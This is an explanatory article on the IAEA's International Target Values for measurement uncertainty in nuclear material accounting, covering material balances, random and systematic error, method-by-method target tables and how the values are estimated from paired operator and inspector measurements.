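# International target values for measurement uncertainty in nuclear material accounting

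## Material balances and measurement error

International target values specify how accurately nuclear plants and inspectors should be able to measure uranium, plutonium and thorium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, publishes them in tables with a row for each combination of method and material. Each target value gives the relative random and systematic standard deviations that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should achieve on a single determination under nominal conditions. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) presents the values as a motivating goal and a reference, but explicitly not as a regulatory requirement.

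Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The objective of the standard safeguards agreement is timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of this material. The IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235. The threshold is higher for material that needs much more processing before it could be used in a weapon: 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%, or 20 tonnes of thorium. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing, so they are not critical masses (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction).

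Measurement error matters more at plants that handle more material, because significant quantities are fixed. A 1% error on 100 kg of plutonium is 1 kg, an eighth of a significant quantity. On 1,000 kg, it is 10 kg, more than one significant quantity.

### Counting items and measuring bulk

Some facilities avoid the problem of measurement error by counting items. At most reactors and reactor fuel stores, the nuclear material sits inside fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods that no one opens on site. The operator lists the assemblies, and an inspector counts them, checks their identities, looks for signs of interference and may take a radiation reading. If the list has 157 assemblies and the pool holds 156, either someone has made a mistake or an assembly is missing. Measurement error cannot explain the difference, so the IAEA expects records and stock at these item facilities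 to match exactly and wants any difference investigated.

Plants that convert, enrich or reprocess uranium and plutonium, or make them into fuel, are called bulk handling facilities because they handle the material as powder, gas or solution. The operator has to measure this material rather than count it, and every measurement has some error. A site may also handle items that can be counted. A fuel factory, for example, takes in powder and sends out finished assemblies. The IAEA may split the factory into separate accounting areas so that the assemblies only need to be counted, which confines the unavoidable gap between recorded and measured amounts to the powder area.

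### Drawing up the balance

The unit of account is the material balance area, a plant or part of a plant where the operator can determine every transfer in and out and can take stock when necessary. From time to time the operator takes a physical inventory, that is, adds up the measured or estimated contents of every batch on hand. Between two stocktakings the operator also keeps a ledger. The ledger starts from the last physical inventory, adds whatever has come in and subtracts whatever has gone out, and the running total is the book inventory. Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the book inventory minus the physical inventory at the end of the period:

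MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Here PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of the increases, Y the sum of the decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end. The increases are mostly receipts but also include plutonium that a reactor produces. The decreases include shipments, waste that the operator has measured and discarded, and losses through nuclear reactions, such as the decay of plutonium-241 in storage.

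A hypothetical plutonium processing plant begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and finds 217.5 kg at the next stocktaking. The book inventory is 200 + 1,000 − 980 = 220 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 220 − 217.5 = 2.5 kg.

A MUF of 2.5 kg does not by itself show that plutonium has been lost, because all four quantities in the balance are measurements. If the scale for receipts reads slightly heavy, the ledger includes plutonium that never arrived. If it reads light, MUF can be negative, an apparent gain of material. Plutonium also settles in pipes, filters and process vessels, where the operator can only estimate the amount. A clerk may copy a number wrongly. The IAEA excludes such copying mistakes from its definition of measurement error, but they still affect MUF.

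A material unaccounted for (MUF) of exactly zero would be odd in a bulk plant. The easiest way to get one is to leave a quantity unmeasured and calculate it by subtraction. If a plant calculates its waste as input minus measured output, its books always balance, but the balance can't reveal missing material because any loss has been recorded as waste.

The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so a stocktaking error cancels when MUF is summed over both periods. If the operator overstates that inventory by 1 kg, MUF is 1 kg too low in the first period and 1 kg too high in the second. Errors in receipts and shipments do not cancel in this way.

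### Who measures

The plant operator and the IAEA both measure the nuclear material. The operator keeps the accounts, measures the batches, takes the inventory, calculates MUF and estimates its uncertainty. The state's safeguards authority (or a regional one, as in the European Union) collects these accounts and reports them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then examine the records and independently measure a selection of the items to verify the operator's declarations.

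The second set of measurements is needed because a theft in a bulk plant can be hidden in two ways. In what safeguards specialists call diversion into MUF, the diverter removes material without falsifying the records. The missing amount appears in MUF, and the diverter hopes the plant's measurements are poor enough for it to pass as error. Comparing MUF with its uncertainty guards against this, and the operator's own figures are enough to do it. In diversion into D (the difference between operator and inspector), the diverter removes material from a container but leaves its declared contents unchanged, so the records are false but still balance. Only someone who measures the container and compares the result with the declaration will detect this, which is why the IAEA cannot base its conclusions on the operator's arithmetic, however careful. In both cases, poor measurement by either the operator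 or the inspector helps the diverter.

### What they measure

An operator calculates how much uranium-235 is in a drum of uranium oxide powder by multiplying several measurement results. If the powder weighs 100 kg, 87% of its mass is uranium, and 4% of the uranium is uranium-235, the drum holds 100 × 0.87 × 0.04 = 3.48 kg of uranium-235.

The operator weighs a drum full and empty and subtracts to find the weight of the material. For a solution in a tank, the operator measures the level and density, then calculates the mass from the volume and density. Weighing and volume measurement, together called bulk measurement, are inexpensive and quick, but they cannot identify the material.

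The other two numbers require sending a sample to a laboratory. This is called destructive analysis because the analyst usually dissolves the sample. The share of uranium can come from a titration, in which the chemist adds a reagent of exactly known strength until the reaction is complete and calculates the uranium from the amount used. The isotopic make-up usually comes from a mass spectrometer, which ionises the atoms and separates them by mass. Inspectors' samples go to the IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria or to approved laboratories in member states.

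Sampling is an easily overlooked source of error. The IAEA's laboratory titrates portions containing about 40 mg of uranium, and the result is applied to a whole drum. If the powder has taken up moisture unevenly, or if nobody stirred the tank, even a flawless analysis gives the wrong answer. Sampling error is large for dirty scrap, which is far from uniform, but negligible for sintered fuel pellets, so inspectors regularly take pellets when they want to test the operator's measurement system.

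The alternative, non-destructive assay, measures the item from outside. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector held against a container can identify the isotopes. Fission releases neutrons in bursts, so a counter that registers neutrons arriving almost together can estimate how much fissioning material is inside. Plutonium also gives off measurable heat. Solodov, Ford and colleagues (2011) compare the two approaches in *Nuclear Material Measurement Techniques and Equipment*, a training course for safeguards staff. Destructive analysis is more accurate, but it is slow and generally very expensive, needs a fixed laboratory and examines only part of the item. Non-destructive assay is quick, often portable, and measures the whole item, even if it is sealed. Its weakness is that other materials in the container affect the measurement. Steel or lead in scrap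 absorbs gamma rays, and hydrogen alters the neutron count. It also depends on the laboratory, because technicians generally calibrate the instruments on items whose contents they know from destructive analysis.

The target values cover all of these methods and range from hundredths of a percent for weighing on a good scale to 10% or more for measuring a sealed waste drum.

### Random and systematic error

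Those percentages are relative standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely results scatter, and a relative standard deviation expresses that scatter as a percentage of the quantity measured. If a method has a relative standard deviation of 0.2%, one standard deviation on a 10 kg batch is 20 g. If results follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds will fall within 20 g of the true value and about 95% within 40 g. The tables mark this convention as "k=1", meaning one standard deviation.

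When a result is the product of several measurements with independent errors, the relative standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the drum above had, for illustration, relative standard deviations of 0.05% for weighing, 0.2% for sampling, 0.1% for the uranium content and 0.1% for the isotopic make-up, the total would be √(0.05² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.25%. Sampling contributes most of this, and a perfect scale would reduce the total by less than 0.01 of a percentage point.

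A material balance adds up hundreds of drums, so the kind of error in each measurement matters a great deal. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, and its average shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, so repeating them does not reduce it. For example, a miscalibrated scale that reads heavy today will read heavy by the same proportion tomorrow. Solodov and colleagues associate precision, getting the same answer every time, with random error, and accuracy, getting close to the true answer, with systematic error.

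Suppose the plutonium plant receives its 1,000 kg in 100 batches of 10 kg, and each measurement has a random error of 0.2%, or 20 g. Some measurements are too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels. The standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of batches, so it is √100 × 20 g = 200 g. This is 0.02% of 1,000 kg, a tenth of the relative error for a single batch.

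If the 0.2% is instead a systematic error that all 100 batches share because they were measured with the same calibration, every batch is off by 20 g in the same direction. The errors add up to 100 × 20 g = 2 kg, which is still 0.2% of 1,000 kg. Measuring more batches would not reduce this percentage.

For n equal batches that carry both kinds of error, the relative standard deviation of the total is

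√(u(r)² / n + u(s)²)

where u(r) is the random part and u(s) the systematic part for one batch. With 0.2% for each, a single batch has a total of 0.28%, and the sum of 100 batches has 0.201%. Nearly all of what remains is systematic. This is why the tables give two figures for each method. Anyone with only the combined 0.28% could not tell whether the total for the year is good to 0.03% or to 0.28%, and on 1,000 kg of plutonium that is the difference between 0.3 kg and 2.8 kg.

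The same arithmetic helps interpret the 2.5 kg of MUF in the invented plant. If receipts, shipments and the two inventories each have a 0.2% random error per 10 kg batch and a 0.2% systematic error independent of the other three, the random errors together come to about 0.3 kg, the systematic errors to about 2.9 kg, and the two combined also to about 2.9 kg. A MUF of 2.5 kg is then less than one standard deviation from zero, so measurement error could easily account for it. For the same reason, the theft of 2.5 kg would not stand out. The discussion of detection below covers how the IAEA turns such a comparison into a formal test.

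If a single calibration covered all four terms instead, a scale that read 0.2% heavy would inflate receipts and shipments alike, and the systematic errors would almost entirely cancel. Only the 0.3 kg of random error would be left, and the same 2.5 kg would lie about eight standard deviations from zero. The effect of a systematic error on the balance therefore depends on which terms share it as well as on its size. Plants can seldom use a single calibration, because the plutonium may come in as a solution in a tank and go out as a powder in cans, and the two need different instruments.

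Recalibration also makes the distinction between random and systematic error less sharp. The IAEA divides systematic error into a long-term part, a bias that lasts for the whole period under analysis, and a short-term part, which lasts only until, for example, the next calibration. If the plant recalibrates four times a year and each calibration introduces an independent error of 0.2%, the four errors partly cancel and the error in the year's total is 0.1%. By measuring certified reference materials, the operator can estimate a long-term bias and correct for it, though never completely, because the correction has its own measurement error.

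## What the tables contain, method by method

Most rows of the 2022 tables give the random part u(r), the systematic part u(s), and their combined total as percentages. The shorthand 0.05/0.1% means that u(r) is 0.05% and u(s) is 0.1%.

The values for chemical and isotopic analysis are mostly round numbers with equal random and systematic parts, because specialists agreed on them after reviewing estimates from past inspections. The values for instruments that measure an item from outside are often ten or more times larger, and their random part usually exceeds the systematic part.

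### Weight and volume

Electronic balances, for items up to 20 kg, have a target of 0.02/0.02%. Heavier items go onto load cells, metal blocks that deform slightly under a weight and carry a gauge that turns the deformation into an electrical signal. Platform load cells have a target of 0.05/0.05% for loads up to 15 tonnes. Load cells that hang from a crane have the same target, although the IAEA allows up to twice as much outdoors. In a gyroscopic scale, the load pushes on a spinning gyroscope, which turns sideways at a speed proportional to the weight. These scales have a target of 0.01/0.01% between 6 and 15 tonnes, the smallest in any of the tables.

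All these figures assume that the item and its container together weigh at least half the scale's capacity. Part of a scale's error is a fixed number of grams at any load, so it is a larger percentage of a lighter load.

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel in acid and measure each batch of solution in an accountability tank. The operator blows air through two narrow tubes that end at different depths in the liquid. The pressure that pushes bubbles out of a tube equals the pressure of the liquid above its open end, and an electronic gauge (an electromanometer) measures it. The pressure difference between the two tubes gives the density, and density and pressure together give the liquid level. The staff convert level into volume with a calibration curve, which they make by filling the tank with known amounts of liquid.

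In new high-throughput plants, the target for this volume is 0.05/0.1% if the tank is full, the liquid is well mixed, and the staff calibrated the tank carefully at a stable temperature. Older plants, whose tanks were not optimised for this measurement, have a target of 0.3/0.2%. If one calibration were used all year, the systematic part alone would be 1 kg for 1,000 kg of plutonium in the new tank and 2 kg in the older one.

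Process tanks, which are usually calibrated less thoroughly, have target values of 0.2/0.2% for concentrated solutions and 1/1% for dilute ones. A tank may also have a fixed error in litres, which a percentage cannot express and which matters more as the tank empties.

### Sampling

The laboratory receives only one pellet, 10 to 20 g of uranium oxide powder, or two 1 mL portions of dissolved spent fuel. The sampling values cover the error in treating that small amount as representative of the whole batch.

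Sintered uranium pellets are so uniform that their target is 0.05/0.05%. The random component is 0.2% for uranium oxide powder, 1% for clean scrap and 10% for dirty scrap. With dirty scrap, analytical error hardly matters, since an error of 0.14% raises the combined figure only from 10% to √(10² + 0.14²) = 10.001%.

The values also depend on the element measured. Mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) is a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. In MOX for ordinary power reactors, the random sampling error is 0.1% for uranium but 0.7% for plutonium, which is a small part of the blend and harder to spread evenly. In fast-reactor MOX, which contains proportionally more plutonium, the random sampling error for plutonium is 0.2%.

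For dissolved spent fuel the target is 0.3/0.2%. The systematic part comes from the airlift, which uses air bubbles to raise the liquid up the sampling line. Some of the liquid evaporates, so the sample always reaches the laboratory slightly too concentrated. Samples of depleted uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the compound that enrichment plants process, can also be unrepresentative. If the operator draws gas from a cylinder without first making its contents uniform, the gas may not match the solid. The sampling target for the isotope ratio is 1/1%, ten times the error of the mass spectrometer that then measures the gas.

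For most materials, the systematic column of the sampling table contains only a star, which means that the value has not yet been defined, not that it is zero. For example, a sampling tool that always takes powder from the top of the drum would cause a systematic error if that powder were drier than the rest, but the table gives no value for this error.

### Uranium and plutonium content

Gravimetry is the most precise way to measure how much uranium a sample contains. The analyst heats the sample in air until all the uranium has become one oxide of known composition, then weighs it. The target is 0.05/0.05% for pure compounds. Any impurity that does not evaporate adds to the weight, so the target applies only to samples with less than 1,000 micrograms of such impurities per gram.

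Titration is less sensitive to impurities. In the standard Davies and Gray method, the analyst converts all the uranium into a single chemical state, then titrates it with an oxidising reagent. The target is 0.1/0.1% for pure compounds and for uranium that contains gadolinium, which some fuel makers add to absorb neutrons. Plutonium titration has a target of 0.15/0.15%. Coulometry measures the electric charge needed to change plutonium from one chemical state to another, and reaches 0.1/0.1% on portions of 4 to 15 mg. Iron reacts at the same time, so the analyst must correct for it or remove it if there is more than 25 micrograms per gram of plutonium.

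Isotope dilution mass spectrometry can measure uranium and plutonium in almost any material, including spent fuel. The analyst adds a spike, which is a known amount of an isotope that is rare or absent in the sample, and mixes the two thoroughly. If the spike is 1 mg of uranium-233 and the mass spectrometer then measures five atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-233, the sample contained five times as many atoms of uranium-238 as the spike had of uranium-233, or about 5.1 mg. Spilling some of the solution after mixing doesn't affect the result, because the ratio stays the same, but the analyst must know exactly how much spike was added.

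The targets for this method depend on the spike and the workplace. With undiluted samples and spikes, the target is 0.15/0.1% in a glove box and 0.2/0.2% in a hot cell, a shielded room where staff handle highly radioactive samples by remote control. If the analyst has to dilute the sample or the spike, the targets rise to 0.2/0.2% in a glove box and 0.3/0.3% in a hot cell. The targets are the same for uranium and plutonium.

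Many reprocessing plants also have a hybrid K-edge densitometer, which passes X-rays through a container of dissolved fuel. Uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly once their energy exceeds its K-edge, the energy needed to knock an electron out of the atom's innermost shell. The size of this jump in absorption gives the uranium concentration. The beam also makes uranium and plutonium emit X-rays at energies characteristic of each element, and the relative strength of these emissions gives the ratio of uranium to plutonium. Dividing the uranium concentration by this ratio gives the plutonium concentration.

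The target is 0.2/0.2% for uranium but 0.8/0.5% for plutonium. Dissolved spent fuel holds only about a hundredth as much plutonium as uranium, so the plutonium signal is weak, and the plutonium result also includes the errors of both measurements. Fission products add a background that the calibration solutions lack. The total for plutonium, 0.94%, is more than three times that of isotope dilution in a hot cell, but the measurement takes at most two and a half hours, in three runs of 1,000 to 3,000 seconds each.

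### Isotope ratios

A mass spectrometer measures the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, and the target depends on the proportion of uranium-235. It is 0.05/0.05% for highly enriched uranium, 0.1/0.1% for low-enriched uranium (1% to 20% uranium-235), 0.2/0.2% for uranium close to its natural 0.7%, and 0.5/0.5% for depleted uranium with about 0.3%. As uranium-235 becomes rarer, fewer of its atoms reach the detector and background signal distorts the ratio more. The IAEA notes that recent work on pellets found that uncertainty also changes within the low-enriched range, so the single value for 1% to 20% may later split into several. Laboratories that feed UF6 gas directly into a gas source instrument have a tighter target of 0.05/0.05% for low-enriched material.

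Plutonium has four such ratios, those of the isotopes 238, 240, 241 and 242 to plutonium-239. The target for the plutonium-240 ratio is 0.1/0.05% in plutonium from fuel that spent a long time in a reactor. The target for the plutonium-238 ratio is 10/10% in plutonium from fuel that spent only a short time there, because that plutonium has only about two atoms of plutonium-238 for every 10,000 of plutonium-239. An error that large has little effect on the total mass, but it does matter when measuring the plutonium's heat, much of which can come from plutonium-238.

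The portable COMPUCEA system lets inspectors measure uranium content and enrichment at the plant. They dissolve about 5 g of the material in nitric acid and dilute it to about 190 g of uranium per litre. An X-ray instrument measures the concentration from the jump in absorption at the L-edge, which is at a lower energy than the K-edge. Two gamma detectors then count the radiation from the uranium-235 in the same solution. For pellets, the targets are 0.2/0.1% for uranium content and 0.2/0.2% for the enrichment of low-enriched uranium. For powder, which takes up moisture, the targets are 0.2/0.2% and 0.25/0.25%. Gadolinium in the fuel can make the measured enrichment up to 0.5% too low unless the inspectors correct for it.

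### Measuring UF6 cylinders with gamma rays

Enriched and natural uranium travels between plants as solid UF6 in thick steel cylinders. An inspector can check the enrichment without opening the cylinder by holding a gamma detector against the wall and counting the 185.7 keV gamma rays that uranium-235 emits. The UF6 absorbs these rays so strongly that only a layer about 1.5 cm thick behind the wall contributes to the count, so the count rate depends on the share of uranium-235 in the uranium and not on the amount of material. Safeguards staff call this the enrichment meter principle. The result describes only the outer layer, and the inspector still needs the weight of the cylinder to work out how much uranium-235 it holds.

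The cylinder's steel wall is a large source of error. According to an attenuation formula that the IAEA gives for one type of detector, a 12.5 mm wall lets through only about a fifth of the gamma rays. The inspector measures the thickness with an ultrasonic gauge, and an error of 0.1 mm changes the measured enrichment by about 1%. Paint and rust can distort the gauge reading, and radiation from other cylinders in the storage yard can add to the count.

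For low-enriched UF6 behind 12.5 mm of steel, the target is 5/2% with a sodium iodide detector, 6/3% with a small handheld monitor, and 2.5/1% with an electrically cooled germanium detector, which is much better at separating gamma rays of nearly equal energy. Cylinders of natural uranium have a thicker wall, 16 mm, and contain much less uranium-235, so by the same formula they yield about a ninth of the counts of a cylinder with 4% enrichment. With the germanium detector, the target rises to 6/1% for natural uranium and 10/3% for depleted uranium. With sodium iodide, the target for depleted uranium is 20/5%, which is too imprecise for accounting but enough to detect enriched uranium in a cylinder labeled as depleted.

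### Neutron counting

An inspector can measure plutonium oxide in its sealed can by placing the can in a neutron counter. Nearly all the spontaneous fissions come from the even-numbered isotopes, mainly plutonium-240, so the rate at which the tubes around the can detect near-simultaneous pairs of neutrons gives the mass of these isotopes. The inspector converts this into total plutonium using the isotopic composition from a mass spectrometer.

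The target for a can of plutonium oxide is 1.0/0.5% for a 300-second measurement in the most common counter. Some neutrons cause further fissions inside the can, which adds neutron pairs. Alpha particles from the plutonium also knock single neutrons out of oxygen and light impurities, and these neutrons can start fissions. Both effects depend on the shape, density and purity of the material, so the calibration works best for cans like those used to make it. For mixed oxide, the target is 2.0/0.5% if plutonium makes up more than 10% of the material and 4.0/1.5% if it makes up less.

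Scrap needs a better method because nobody knows its impurities in advance. Multiplicity counters register triplets of neutrons as well as single neutrons and pairs. From these three rates, the inspector can calculate the rate of spontaneous fission, the extra fissions, and the neutrons from alpha particles. For clean mixed-oxide scrap, the target falls from 5/2% in the ordinary counter to 4/1% in the multiplicity counter, which halves the systematic part. For dirty scrap, the multiplicity counter's target is 5/1%. The multiplicity counter needs 80 detector tubes instead of 18 and takes about twice as long.

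Waste drums have a target of 10/5%. A 200-litre drum may hold anything from gloves to metal tools, and plastics and other hydrogen-rich materials slow and absorb neutrons before they reach the detectors. The operator estimates this effect by placing a small neutron source next to the drum and comparing the count with that from an empty drum. The correction works poorly if the waste is uneven and the plutonium sits in one corner. The 11% total error for a drum still matters less than the 1.1% total for a can, because it amounts to about 1 g in a drum holding 10 g of plutonium, compared with 22 g in a can holding 2 kg.

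Uranium-235 emits too few neutrons on its own to measure, so for fresh uranium fuel assemblies the inspector adds an external neutron source that causes fissions. In the older instrument, 12 fuel rods that contain gadolinium reduce the result by about 20%. The inspector corrects for this using the gadolinium content that the operator declares, so the check on the operator depends partly on the operator's own figure. A newer design screens out the slow neutrons that gadolinium absorbs most strongly, which cuts the effect to 3.2%. The target for these assemblies falls from 4/2% to 2/1.5%.

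The main rows of the 2022 tables, as relative standard deviations in percent (k=1), are:

| Step | Method and material | u(r) | u(s) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Weight | Platform load cell, up to 15 t | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Volume | Accountability tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Volume | Accountability tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
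| Sampling | Uranium oxide pellets | 0.05 | 0.05 | not given |
| Sampling | Uranium oxide powder, for uranium content | 0.2 | no value yet | not given |
| Sampling | Dirty uranium scrap | 10 | no value yet | not given |
| Sampling | Dissolved spent fuel, for element content | 0.3 | 0.2 | not given |
| Element content | Titration, pure uranium compounds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Element content | Isotope dilution, glove box, undiluted | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
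| Element content | Isotope dilution, hot cell, undiluted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Element content | Hybrid K-edge, uranium in spent fuel solution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Element content | Hybrid K-edge, plutonium in spent fuel solution | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Element content | COMPUCEA, uranium in pellets | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Isotopes | COMPUCEA, low enrichment in pellets | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Isotopes | Mass spectrometry, low-enriched uranium | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
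| Isotopes, from outside | Sodium iodide, low-enriched UF6 cylinder | 5 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Isotopes, from outside | Cooled germanium, low-enriched UF6 cylinder | 2.5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Mass, from outside | Neutron counter, plutonium oxide can | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Mass, from outside | Neutron counter, mixed oxide, over 10% plutonium | 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Mass, from outside | Neutron counter, mixed oxide, under 10% plutonium | 4 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
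| Mass, from outside | Neutron counter, waste drum | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

### Conditions and missing values

A target value applies only under the conditions the IAEA attaches to it, most commonly a measuring time. Radioactive decay is random, so the relative scatter in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the measuring time. If an inspector cuts a 300-second measurement to 75 seconds, the part of the random error that comes from counting doubles. The systematic part stays the same, because errors such as an incorrect wall thickness don't depend on measuring time.

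Concentration affects the targets most for measurements on solutions. The K-edge values for uranium apply only above 150 g per litre. For solutions between 1 and 50 g per litre, the same equipment can use X-ray fluorescence alone, but the target is 2/2%, ten times as high. The target for plutonium in dilute waste, which laboratories measure by counting alpha particles, is 7/7%.

Shielding can rule out the best gamma-ray method for finding the isotopic composition of plutonium. That method uses low-energy radiation, which passes through less than 3 mm of steel but hardly at all through more than 10 mm. For plutonium from short reactor use, the target for the plutonium-240 share is 1.5/0.8% with this method. Through thicker walls, the inspector has to use higher-energy gamma rays, and the target rises to 6.2/1.7%.

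The target values for measuring enrichment by gamma ray assume uniform material and include no allowance for sampling. One family of methods compares gamma rays from uranium-235 with those from the decay products of uranium-238. These products take months to build up after chemical processing, so the uranium should have been processed at least six months before the measurement, unless the inspector knows the processing date and corrects for it.

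Some entries are empty. In the table for measuring total uranium and plutonium mass with gamma rays, only one of the 18 rows has a value (6/3%, for the fuel plates and rods of research reactors). The empty rows include uranium oxide powder, waste drums, scrap drums and material left in pipes and ventilation ducts. COMPUCEA has no value for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA prints some values in blue to mark them as prospective, meaning provisional until enough inspection data exist.

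### Worked example: a drum of low-enriched powder

The drum from the earlier example holds 3.48 kg of uranium-235, the product of its weight (100 kg), uranium content (87%) and enrichment (4%). The last two factors come from samples, so there are five sources of error:

| Source of error | u(r) | u(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing on a platform load cell | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sampling for uranium content | 0.2 | no value yet |
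| Titration | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sampling for isotopes | 0.05 | no value yet |
| Mass spectrometry | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As before, the relative errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, once for the random parts and once for the systematic parts:

u(r) = √(0.05² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.25%

u(s) = √(0.05² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.15%

The total is √(0.25² + 0.15²), which comes to 0.30% when calculated from the unrounded parts, or about 10 g of uranium-235. The mass spectrometer's value strictly applies to the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, but at 4% enrichment the relative error in the uranium-235 share is almost the same.

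This rule assumes the errors are independent. If two steps share a cause of error, such as the same faulty reference material, and push the result in the same direction, their errors add directly. Two systematic errors of 0.1% would then come to 0.2% instead of 0.14%.

Sampling again contributes most of the random part. For a single drum, combining four independent samples from different parts of the drum into one would halve both sampling errors and lower the random part from 0.25% to 0.18%, whereas a perfect mass spectrometer would lower it only to 0.23%.

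The missing systematic values for sampling matter more when the operator measures many drums. For 100 such drums, containing 348 kg of uranium-235 in total and measured under the same calibrations, the random errors nearly average out and the total has an error of 0.15%, or 0.53 kg. If sampling for uranium content also had a systematic error of 0.2%, equal to its random error, the error in the total would be 0.25%, or 0.87 kg. The 0.15% is therefore a lower bound, and the true error depends on how the plant takes its samples.

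The tables give no target value for measuring the drum's total uranium-235 from outside, because the row for oxide powder is empty. Europe's neutron counters for large uranium items have a target of 3/1%, but they only take canisters of 1 to 15 kg. An inspector can still weigh the drum and measure its enrichment through the wall, typically 1.5 mm of steel. The target for this enrichment measurement is 2/1% with a cooled germanium detector. The combined uncertainty is then about 2.2%, or 78 g of uranium-235, more than seven times the laboratory figure. The inspector also has to accept the operator's figure of 87% for the uranium content, since the gamma measurement does not measure it.

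For 100 drums, the outside measurement has an error of about 3.6 kg, nearly all of it systematic. But it takes only about five minutes of counting per drum and doesn't require opening them.

COMPUCEA lies between the two. With the same weighing and sampling errors, its values for powder combine to about 0.5%, or 17 g per drum. This calculation treats the uranium concentration and enrichment results as independent, which is not quite right because the enrichment calculation uses the measured concentration.

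## How the values are estimated from operator and inspector measurements

Most target values are based on records of past inspections. Each time an inspector measures an item, the IAEA stores the result with the operator's declared value. Its database of these pairs covers more than 30 years of inspections at plants around the world. IAEA analysts calculate how much the paired values usually differ and use this to estimate the size of the operators' and inspectors' measurement errors. Specialists from laboratories, plants and safeguards authorities then review the estimates and agree on the values in the tables.

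Analysts call this a top-down estimate because it starts from the results and works back to the errors. In a bottom-up estimate, the analyst quantifies each known source of error in the measuring process, such as the balance, the reference material or the counting time, and combines them. The IAEA wants the target values to cover every source of error, but a bottom-up estimate leaves out those that nobody has identified or can easily quantify.

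### From pairs to relative differences

In the top-down procedure, analysts take the historical pairs of operator and inspector measurements for one method and material from the database, check the quality of the data and remove outliers. They then run an analysis of variance on the differences within the pairs, which splits the scatter into a random and a systematic part.

The analysts use relative differences so that they can compare large and small items. If the operator declares 2,000 g of plutonium in a can and the inspector measures 1,990 g, the relative difference is (2,000 − 1,990) / 2,000 = 0.5%. Ideally they would divide by the true content, but it is unknown, so they use the operator's value. This is a better substitute than the inspector's value because operators often rely on laboratory analysis, and inspectors on less accurate instruments outside the container. According to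 Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, the substitute is good enough as long as its relative standard deviation is below about 20%, which is usually true of the operator's value but sometimes not of the inspector's.

The analysts also group the differences, usually by inspection, because one calibration often serves for a whole visit.

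### The error model

The analysis needs a formula for how a measured value arises from the true one. Burr and colleagues use this model for one item in one inspection:

Operator's value = T × (1 + S_O + R_O)

Inspector's value = T × (1 + S_I + R_I)

T is the true content of the item. S_O and S_I are the systematic errors of the operator and the inspector. They are the same for every item in one inspection and change from one inspection to the next. R_O and R_I are the random errors, which change with every item. All four errors average zero and are independent of each other. The analysts want to know the standard deviations of these errors, which are u_O(s) and u_I(s) for the systematic errors and u_O(r) and u_I(r) for the random ones.

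The model multiplies the errors by T, and this assumes that an item with twice the plutonium has twice the error in grams. In an additive model, the error is a fixed number of grams. According to *Report on the Workshop on Reference Material needs*, by Aregbe, Toivonen and colleagues, Claude Norman of the IAEA explained at a workshop in Luxembourg in 2013 that the agency multiplies because its databases hold relative standard deviations. Norman's version of the model also included a bias as a third component.

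When the analysts subtract one value from the other and divide, the true content almost drops out:

Relative difference ≈ (S_O − S_I) + (R_O − R_I)

Within one inspection, S_O − S_I is the same for every item, so it shifts all the differences together and adds nothing to their scatter. Only the random errors scatter them. Between inspections, the systematic errors change too, and the average difference moves. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent errors add up even when one error is subtracted from the other, because each is as likely to be positive as negative. This gives two equations:

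Variance within inspections = u_O(r)² + u_I(r)²

Variance between inspections = u_O(s)² + u_I(s)²

The second equation holds once the analysts subtract the random error remaining in each inspection's average. The method is an analysis of variance "with random effects" because it treats the inspections as a random sample of all possible inspections. The aim is to learn how much the systematic error varies in general, rather than the error of any one inspection.

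### A worked example

Suppose inspectors visit a plant three times and measure four drums each time, with these invented results:

| Inspection | Relative differences (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5, −0.1, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.2 |

To estimate the random error, the analyst subtracts each inspection's average from its differences. The squares of the results add up to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.26 = 0.56 for the three inspections. Dividing by 9 (twelve values minus the three averages) gives a variance of 0.062. Its square root, 0.25%, is the combined random error of operator and inspector.

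The three averages have a mean of 0.1%, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.26. Dividing by 2 (three averages minus one for the estimated mean) gives a variance of 0.13. Random error contributes 0.062 / 4 = 0.016 of this, because each average covers four drums. Subtracting it leaves 0.114, and the square root of that, 0.34%, is the combined systematic error.

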